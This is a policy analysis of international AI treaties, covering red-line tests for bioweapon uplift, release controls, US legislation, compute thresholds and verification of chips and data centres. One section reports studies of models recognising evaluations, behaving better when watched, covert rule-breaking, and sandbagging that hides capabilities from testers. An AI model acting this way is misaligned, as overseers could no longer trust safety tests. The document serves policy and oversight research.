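1. **Definition.** "Weapons" becomes pathogens that could cause an epidemic. "Actors" becomes people with no advanced training in biology. "Increase" needs a baseline, which here is what such people can do with the internet alone.
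2. **Test.** Every model above a compute threshold first takes a written test of laboratory knowledge. A model that scores above a set mark goes on to a randomised trial. Half the volunteers have the model and half have only the internet, and all of them attempt the same laboratory steps with a harmless virus. Testers use a version of the model without safeguards, since thieves and skilled users can often get round them.
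3. **Threshold.** The model crosses the red line if it raises the share of volunteers who finish by 20 percentage points or more.
4. **Safety margin.** The developer must show an increase of less than 15 points. The gap allows for better prompts and tools that users discover later, and for attackers who try harder than volunteers.
5. **Tester.** An accredited public institute runs the trial, and an institute from another state party checks the analysis. The developer may advise on how to get the best performance from its model but does not mark the result.
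6. **Consequence.** Training and release stop until a changed model passes.

The operative clause could then be short:

> If an accredited institute cannot confirm with 95% confidence that a model's uplift is below 15 percentage points, the national authority shall, within 72 hours, order the developer to stop training and releasing the model and to secure its weights. A party whose authority fails to issue or enforce this order is in breach.

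Under this wording, a dangerous test result triggers a duty, and the state commits a breach only if it fails to carry out that duty on time. Other governments could recognise such a failure from a date and a document, even if they still argued about the biology.

The clause also settles who bears the burden of proof, which can matter more than the threshold. Suppose 8 of 50 volunteers finish a task with the model (16%) and 3 of 50 finish it without the model (6%), a difference of 10 points. With groups this small, the usual 95% range for the true difference runs from about −2 to 22 points. A government that had to prove the model dangerous would fail because the true effect could be zero, and a developer that had to show an effect below 15 points would fail because it could be 22. With 500 people in each group and the same percentages, the range would narrow to about 6 to 14 points, and the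 model would pass. But a trial with 1,000 volunteers is slow and expensive, and developers release new models every few months.

### How the tests go wrong

Written tests and laboratory trials can give conflicting results. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of difficult laboratory questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. That summer, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted the core steps of building a virus. Of those who could use the AI models of the time, 5.2% completed them, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

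A treaty that relied on the written test would have stopped o3, while one that relied on the trial would probably have let similar models through. The trial was more realistic, but it does not prove those models were harmless. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

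Luca Righetti argues that a model that does badly on a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues add that small changes to the prompts can alter a model's score considerably. A quick first test will therefore produce many false alarms. Suppose developers submit 200 models in a year, of which ten are dangerous. A test that catches nine in ten of the dangerous models and wrongly flags one in ten of the safe ones would flag 28 models, 19 of them safe, and miss one dangerous model. The slower trial is needed to clear the 19 safe models, but it would not catch the dangerous one that the first test missed.

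Righetti's reasoning also assumes that a model performs as well as it can when tested. But many models can tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 concluded that models were recognising tests more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

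A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported that training cut covert rule-breaking by o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. They also found that models behaved better when they classified a situation as a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

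These results weaken red lines on behaviour the most, because passing a test may show only that a model behaves well when observed. Capability tests have a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. In an exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners published in December 2025, one team trained models to hide their abilities, and another could not reliably identify them. Briefly training the models on correct answers did bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing, which made them look like sandbaggers.

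A treaty should therefore give testers enough access to retrain a model, not just question it. Developers will resist this because it means letting outsiders handle their most valuable property. Behavioural lines also need monitoring after release, and the incident reports discussed earlier would provide some of it.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. It proposes requiring that proof anyway, as regulators do with nuclear plants, and letting developers redesign their systems until they can provide it. Applied literally, this could halt most frontier development. That may be the right policy if the danger is extinction, but the governments that host the leading companies would be unlikely to agree to such a rule.

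### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies on the judgement of institutions instead of a fixed list of red lines. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and test every model above it at intervals during development. They would consider loss of control, other malfunctions and deliberate misuse. Developers could keep building more powerful models unless the institutes found the risk unacceptable, in which case the states in the treaty would have to make sure that development paused.

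The proposal would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and it makes no exception for a joint international laboratory. Institutes could demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that risks stay below a set level. Accredited private firms could audit a developer's security and management. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would work only if the United States and China joined.

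Its flexibility is attractive because a list of red lines written in 2026 will miss dangers that nobody has thought of. But the proposal does not specify how the institutes would settle disagreements. If one institute could order a pause, a government could use its own institute to hold back a rival's companies. If all had to agree, the developer's home institute could block any finding. One compromise, based on the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on challenge inspections, would be to let a finding of unacceptable risk stand unless three-quarters of the institutes voted to reject it.

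Not every institute would see the same evidence. The review notes that some tests need such deep access and high security clearance that an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, and the other institutes would have to accept their results. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

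The proposed standard of evidence does not cover inconclusive results. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause begins only when they determine that it does pose one, which puts the burden on the institutes. A result like that of the trial with 50 people in each group would meet neither condition, and the proposal does not say whether development would continue. Many real results will be inconclusive, so the treaty should require a pause in such cases, or at least a short one while testing continues.

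The institutes would also be under heavy pressure. Most belong to governments that want their own companies to lead, the kind of conflict of interest that Japan's nuclear regulator had before Fukushima. A pause could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the developer would usually know the model better than the officials examining it. Ministers could claim that national security required an exception, as participants in London expected. The false-alarm figures make a few unnecessary pauses likely, and after those even a well-run institute might hesitate to order another.

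An automatic trigger like the one in the illustrative clause would help, because no official would have to choose between the company and the treaty. Companies and ministries would then lobby to change the annex that sets the test. Raising the limit from 15 points to 25 would attract far less attention than overruling a finding against a named model. The treaty could guard against weaker limits by requiring a larger majority to loosen a threshold than to tighten it, and by keeping the old threshold for any model already under test.

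## How could a treaty control the release of powerful models?

A red line is useful only while governments can still stop a model that crosses it. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them. A treaty on release has to specify at what stage states will intervene and which models are powerful enough to justify intervention.

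### Five points of control

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights on thousands of chips over weeks or months. Governments could require notice or approval before training begins, and could order a halt partway through. The developer usually then uses the model inside the company, where it may write code or run experiments before the public hears of it. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal system of this kind. After that, the developer may give access to a few customers, and later to anyone who opens an account. Some developers also publish the weights.

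A developer keeps a model's weights on computers it owns or rents until it publishes them. Until then, it can close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Harm already done may be permanent, but the developer can prevent more. It loses this control once it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the file, run it offline and pass it on, so deleting the original download page achieves little. Users can also remove the safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found this took minutes and a few dozen training examples.

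Stealing a model's weights has the same result as publishing them, so a treaty would need rules on protecting weights from the day training starts. Public access to a model also lets a rival collect its answers and train a cheaper imitation on them. This technique, called distillation, usually copies only part of what the original can do.

### Consent before import: the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety covers living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds, which, like AI models, can spread after release. Governments adopted it in 2000, it took effect in 2003, and it has more than 170 parties. Its main procedure, advance informed agreement, applies before an exporter first ships a modified organism to a country for release into the environment.

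The exporter or its government must notify the importing state in writing, describing the organism, the modification and the intended use. The importing state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. A risk assessment then compares the modified organism with its unmodified parent, and the importing state can make the exporter conduct and pay for the assessment. Within 270 days of receiving the notice, the importing state must approve the shipment, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. If the importing state misses the deadline, the exporter cannot treat its silence as consent. The importing state may refuse while the science is still uncertain, and it can change its decision when new evidence appears.

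The full procedure applies to only a small part of the trade. Most modified crops cross borders as grain for food, animal feed or processing, and the protocol has a lighter procedure for these, based on shared information and each importer's own law. The United States, Canada and Argentina, three of the largest growers of modified crops, never joined. Their exporters must still obey the law of the country they sell to, so an importing state keeps control over what enters even if the exporting state hasn't joined.

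A similar procedure could work for a model that runs on the developer's servers. Suppose an American company wanted to offer a new model in Kenya. The American authority would send Kenya's national authority the test results and a description of the model, and the company would refuse Kenyan accounts until Kenya decided. Some people would disguise their location to gain access, but most businesses and public bodies would probably comply. The 270-day deadline would be far too long, since a developer may have replaced the model by then. The treaty would also have to define which updates count as a new model, because developers change their models constantly, while a seed variety stays much the same from one shipment to the next.

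The Cartagena Protocol's consent procedure does not fit published weights, because nobody ships them to a particular country. Once a company posts them online, people can download them anywhere, including in countries that would have refused them. If every state had a veto, one refusal would ban release worldwide, but if the developer's own government decided alone, every other country would face a risk it had not accepted. States would have to decide on weights collectively, and the protocol has no procedure for that.

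### Two laboratories for smallpox

The smallpox virus is a closer precedent for open weights, because governments agreed to keep it in as few places as possible. About 75 laboratories held the virus in the mid-1970s. In 1978 it escaped from one at the University of Birmingham in England and killed a photographer who worked on the floor above. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and urged laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to an approved site. By 1984 only two laboratories officially held the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to the Vector institute in Siberia in 1994.

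WHO teams inspect both sites about every two years, and a WHO committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome. These rules come from resolutions and recommendations, not a treaty. Governments have argued since the 1990s about whether to destroy the last stocks and have repeatedly put off the decision.

Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978, but the confinement was never complete. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after emigrating to the United States that the Soviet Union had made smallpox by the tonne as a weapon while it held one of the two approved collections. In 2014 American government scientists clearing out a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. Confining samples might also not be enough, because by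 2017 a Canadian team had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by post for about $100,000.

An equivalent rule for AI would keep a model's weights in a few declared data centres, with regular security inspections and outside approval for each research project. This would suit a model that had failed a red-line test. The illustrative clause on weapons would order the developer to secure such a model's weights, and the smallpox rules give some idea of how. Such rules would be much harder to apply to a commercial model, because a developer with millions of customers runs copies of the weights in many data centres.

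Confinement also cannot stop someone else from building an equivalent. A rival developer can train a model to the same level without the original weights, just as the Canadian team did not need a sample of horsepox. Confining the weights therefore delays the spread of equivalent models, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly training gets cheaper.

### American practice in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic made its own decision to withhold its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. This was the year's most prominent restricted release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

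The restricted stage had lasted about two months. Defenders can use such a delay to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools, but if a company chooses its first customers, it decides whose systems benefit first. A treaty could reserve some early access for hospitals, power companies and software maintainers in other countries.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in the American debate after the Mythos announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. These agencies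 also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

The government can then have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the arrangement is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or clearance for a model.

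The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Open-source developers saw little of it in advance, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). This arrangement is poor for controlling weights, because the developers most likely to publish them know least about the rules. The government has since moved towards outside checks, and the leading companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

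Three proposals in Congress would back such checks with legal powers, but none has become law. The table compares them with the executive order, using the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Measure | Models covered | When the check comes | Who checks | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Those above a classified level of hacking ability | Up to 30 days before selected partners get access | Government agencies | None |
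| FRONTIER Act | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Continuously, for the largest developers | Licensed independent organisations | Temporary emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Before release | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block release |

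In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Only this bill would let officials set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy, and present the bill as a minimum that US states can exceed.

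The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues describe this as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach", which suggests that developers find the current voluntary scheme hard to refuse.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on publicity and audits. Its emergency power covers training and internal use as well as release, but each order is short. Under the July text, a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary makes a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer objects, the Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing. These details come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who has since revised the bill. Time limits protect companies from officials who are overcautious or biased. But if an order lapsed for even a day, the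 developer could publish the model's weights, and no later order could undo that.

### The strictest draft

The most restrictive detailed proposal would stop frontier training, so few decisions about release would arise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to prevent AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards such AI as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council.

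The main limit in the proposal, published in November 2025, is a ban on AI training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which it calls the "Strict Threshold". Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, while smaller runs would need no approval or monitoring. The coalition would also prohibit concentrations of chips greater than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

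The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster a group could legally keep unmonitored, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, which is realistic for training, they would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A group with such a cluster might therefore evade the approval rule, but it would struggle to carry out a prohibited run. Finishing one in a month would take about 800 chips, which are much harder to hide.

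The ban would apply to training runs well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models like these, but nobody could train new ones at that scale. They accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful advances, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

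*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out similar limits as treaty articles. It would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, which would stop developers from making an old model much stronger through large amounts of new training. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would have to send an international agency the training code and an estimate of the compute. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend its review any number of times.

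This default treats the agency's silence as consent, whereas under the Cartagena Protocol silence never means consent. The default is defensible for a small training run that the agency can still pause. It would be dangerous for a release of weights, which can't be reversed, because an understaffed agency could approve one by failing to reply.

Neither text could recall weights that people already have. Under the November draft, anyone could still use up to 10²² FLOP to modify those models without approval, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

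### How a compute threshold wears away

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. If that rate continues:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 6ᵗ

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 4.6 × 10²³ in three. A developer could then reach it without breaking the draft agreement's ban at 10²⁴. After five years it would take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in under three weeks. The five-year figure is much less certain than the others, because trends rarely hold that long and some new methods save less compute in small training runs than in large ones.

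A compute threshold would have to fall sixfold a year to keep covering the same capability. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would instead let officials raise its threshold by rule, and raising it would make the problem worse. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is also long at that rate, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fifteenfold before most of the act's measures took effect.

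The *Tentative Draft* would let the head of its international agency change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, which is quicker than amending a treaty. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it, by majority vote if the members could not reach consensus. Governments may not want to give one official so much power over their companies.

Erosion also explains the most intrusive part of the November 2025 proposal, its restrictions on research. If limits on studying new training methods slowed the efficiency gain from sixfold to twofold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would still take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, well above the ban's threshold. But research is harder to inspect than chips, because an idea can be sent in an email. Scher and colleagues would monitor research partly through interviews and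 whistleblowers. They would also have to persuade governments to forbid scientists from doing and publishing research that is legal almost everywhere today.

Some capable models already fall well below the training compute thresholds in American law and bills. Scher and colleagues counted DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier in late 2025. They estimate that training each model took at most a twentieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. They also note that training compute can be estimated confidently for only some models because public data is lacking, so a regulator may not know that a model has crossed a threshold unless the developer reports it.

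A treaty could use capability as the trigger instead, as the June executive order does. This would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, and it wouldn't become outdated as algorithms improve. However, it would apply later than a compute threshold, because nobody can test a model until training has at least begun, and the test results can be wrong. Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but other governments would have to trust the American results.

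The FRONTIER Act adds a third kind of trigger, based on a developer's finances. Its strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Better algorithms would not weaken a spending threshold so directly, but the threshold would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

Compute and capability triggers probably work best together. A low compute threshold could determine which developers must give notice and submit their models for testing, and the test results could determine how widely developers may release each model. A harmless model above the threshold would face only some paperwork and delay, so negotiators could set the threshold well below the compute used for frontier models.

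Modified models would still leave a gap. Under the EU's rules, someone who alters another company's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the change is significant. As Gomes points out, the most dangerous changes, those that remove safeguards, need hardly any compute. A regulator can act against a company that offers an altered model as a service, but it may never learn of one running on a private computer. Testing therefore has to happen before the weights are released, on the assumption that somebody will alter them.

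### Should a treaty restrict open weights?

Much of the world depends on open weights to run advanced AI itself. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. A government without such clusters can download a smaller model and adapt it on ordinary servers, without sending its citizens' data to a foreign company. Gomes argues that restricting open weights would deepen dependence on foreign companies and push people towards less visible sources.

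His evidence for that displacement is mostly indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in under a year. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people get around controls on chips and chatbots, but they are weak evidence on whether a ban on publishing new weights would fail. Weights can leak or be stolen, just as chips can be smuggled, but someone has to make a model before it can leak, and very few companies can make a frontier model.

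Gomes also argues that restricting weights misses the real weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples and less than $0.20, using the retraining service that OpenAI sold to customers. The finding shows that closed models need protection too, but it does not make them as risky as open ones. OpenAI could screen the examples, close the customer's account or withdraw the service, none of which is possible when the model is running on someone else's computer.

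The argument about rivals is harder to answer. If one country restricts open weights, developers elsewhere can publish similar models and win its customers. Scher and colleagues, who favour far stricter controls, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a good reason not to rely on national restrictions, but a weaker objection to a treaty that would bind both countries.

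Gomes would build controls into chips instead of restricting weights, so that a chip could prove what it was running and block large, unapproved jobs. He acknowledges that older chips lack these features, that checking so many devices would be difficult, and that the system could threaten civil liberties. It would also do little about small models that already run on home computers. Chip controls could make large-scale misuse harder, but for now they do not replace careful decisions about which weights to publish.

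The two sides may disagree less about most models than their language suggests. A treaty could restrict only the few models with the most dangerous capabilities, so the smaller models that Gomes wants for poorer countries could stay open. One possible rule would let a developer publish the weights of a model above the compute threshold only after it had offered access through its own servers for six months and the treaty's technical body had approved the release. The six months would reveal some of the ways people tried to misuse the model and give software owners time to fix flaws that it could exploit. If the technical body made no decision, the developer could offer access through its servers, which it could later withdraw, but could not publish the weights.

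Countries that gave up the most capable open models would want something in return. Gomes accepts that subsidised access through monitored cloud services would keep more users visible to auditors. But a model on a foreign server is worth less to a government than one on its own servers, because the supplier can raise the price or cut off access during a dispute. The treaty would need to guarantee supply, much as Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. Most suppliers would be in the United States or China, so the guarantee would be worth little unless it limited their right to cut a customer off.

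## Could inspectors tell whether states were complying?

Inspectors could probably find a very large AI data centre and count its chips. They would find it harder to establish what those chips had computed, and harder still to show that a country had no small, secret site. Their chance of catching a breach would therefore depend largely on how much compute the breach required.

### How AI differs from nuclear material

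Plutonium is radioactive, difficult to make and impossible to copy. If someone steals some, the remaining stock weighs less. Stealing a model's weights by copying them leaves the original unchanged, so nuclear-style accounting cannot detect the theft. Inspectors also cannot tell from checking the declared copy whether others exist.

Software also gives inspectors little to measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that had identical first stages. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. Inspectors could tell the two apart with a neutron detector because they carried different warheads. A permitted AI model and a forbidden one, however, can run on the same servers and look identical from outside.

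Private companies own most frontier models, and part of the models' value lies in methods that an inspector might learn. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same cluster of chips may also serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run would therefore often work among secrets that the owner is entitled to keep.

Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. Hatz reviewed works in which Chesterman, Cha, and Law and Ho doubt that an agency like the IAEA could keep track of software that spreads widely and changes quickly. Hausenloy and Dennis expect AI to develop faster than such an institution could respond. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that verification could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, provided governments concentrate on chips and develop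 the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that releasing trained weights could undermine the controls.

Advanced chips are expensive, and very few companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors. Aaron Scher, who led the writing of the strict draft agreement discussed earlier, estimated in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that about three factories make all the main processor parts.

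The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, objects that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. This is a strong argument against capping a country's overall AI power. It is weaker against requiring states to declare large training runs, since inspectors would then only need to find and monitor the chips capable of them.

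### Six sources of evidence

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. It divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. It finds that the proposals focus most on monitored chips, although hidden chips are the hardest problem.

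States would start by declaring their data centres and chips. An agency could compare these declarations with manufacturers' sales records and follow each new chip from the factory to its destination, which would expose missing shipments. The declarations would reveal less about chips sold before the system began, and they would not reliably show what any chip was doing. No worldwide registry exists yet, but public information already covers many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites.

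Satellite images and electricity records can reveal sites that a state does not declare. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size. In one test, software searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below 10 MW. Electricity records are less distinctive because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load. Both methods work today for large sites, but neither shows what a data centre is computing.

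Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips, check serial numbers and look for places where more could be hidden. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests that they also watch the exits during a search and check for secret rooms at declared data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors who count chips also learn little about how those chips were used before the visit.

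Records of computing work could fill that gap. A company would log each job, the chips it used and the model involved. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of jobs on other machines and compare the results. This would expose false entries, but not jobs the company never logged. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that users could disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one, much as people trick a chatbot's filters.

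Companies could start logging their compute use now, but methods for checking those logs are still being researched. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how much compute they use to make models more capable. They conclude that basic logs would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Even that error could matter, because a company with a million H100s could hide the equivalent of 60,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under six weeks.

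Chips could also provide data about themselves. In a simple version that checks only location, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 km away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as novel and, unlike the established practice of site visits, not invasive. The method can show that a chip has left its declared city, but not how the chip is used.

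Chips that reported their workloads would be far more useful, but they are not ready. Scher warns that the chips might belong to a government skilled enough to tamper with them, and that current chips are not secure enough to prevent this. A cruder alternative is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Large training runs need chips to exchange a lot of data, while answering users' questions needs much less, so slow connections would hinder only training. The limits would become less effective as developers got better at training across scattered sites.

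People who work on a secret project may reveal what instruments miss, as the defector Pasechnik did about the Soviet germ weapons programme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that governments could start using human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, within a year. But inspectors cannot rely on defections, and a government can limit the number of people who know about a small site. A lack of reported violations would therefore be weak evidence of compliance, especially in a country that punishes informers severely.

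### How many sites would inspectors have to visit?

Suppose a country has declared 100 data centres, two of which are breaking the treaty, and inspectors visit 20 at random. They miss both if the two offending sites are among the 80 they don't visit:

chance of missing both = (80 ÷ 100) × (79 ÷ 99) ≈ 64%

The inspectors therefore have about a 36% chance of visiting at least one offending site. They would have to visit 69 sites to raise this to 90%. If they instead visited a new random sample of 20 sites every quarter, and both breaches lasted all year, the chance would be about 83%. However, a training run may last only a few weeks, and the operator could remove the evidence before the next visit.

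These figures also assume that an inspector always recognises a breach. If inspectors recognised only half the breaches at the sites they visited, a single round of 20 visits would have about a 19% chance of detecting a breach.

Other evidence can improve the odds more cheaply than extra visits. Suppose electricity records and chip sales narrowed the suspects to 30 sites, including the two in breach. Inspectors who visited 20 of them would find at least one of the two about 90% of the time. This is the best argument for using several imperfect methods together. However, a government that knew which signs attracted inspectors would try to avoid showing them.

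Whether a 36% risk deters anyone depends on what they stand to gain or lose. A company that could lose its licence might well obey, but a government that expected secret training to give it a lasting military lead might accept a much higher risk.

### Why undeclared sites are harder

If the two offending sites are undeclared, inspectors could visit all 100 declared data centres and find nothing wrong. Iraq exploited this weakness in the 1980s. For AI, the danger depends on how many chips a state can hide. The table assumes that H100s run at half their maximum speed, as in the earlier estimates of training time.

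| Size of hidden site | Power | Appearance | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Over 100 MW | Very large and difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 MW | Unusual cooling equipment, visible from space | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 23 days | 6 years |
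| 100 H100s | About 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months | 63 years |

A treaty that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would therefore be far easier to verify than the ban at 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. To break the looser limit within a year, a violator would need several thousand hidden chips. A thousand chips could break the stricter one in about three weeks, and satellites would probably miss them. The strictest proposals therefore rely most on the weakest verification methods. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, thresholds would have to fall too, making verification harder.

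Inspectors would have many more places to search if they had to include smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A secret site might not resemble a data centre, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as 100 H100s.

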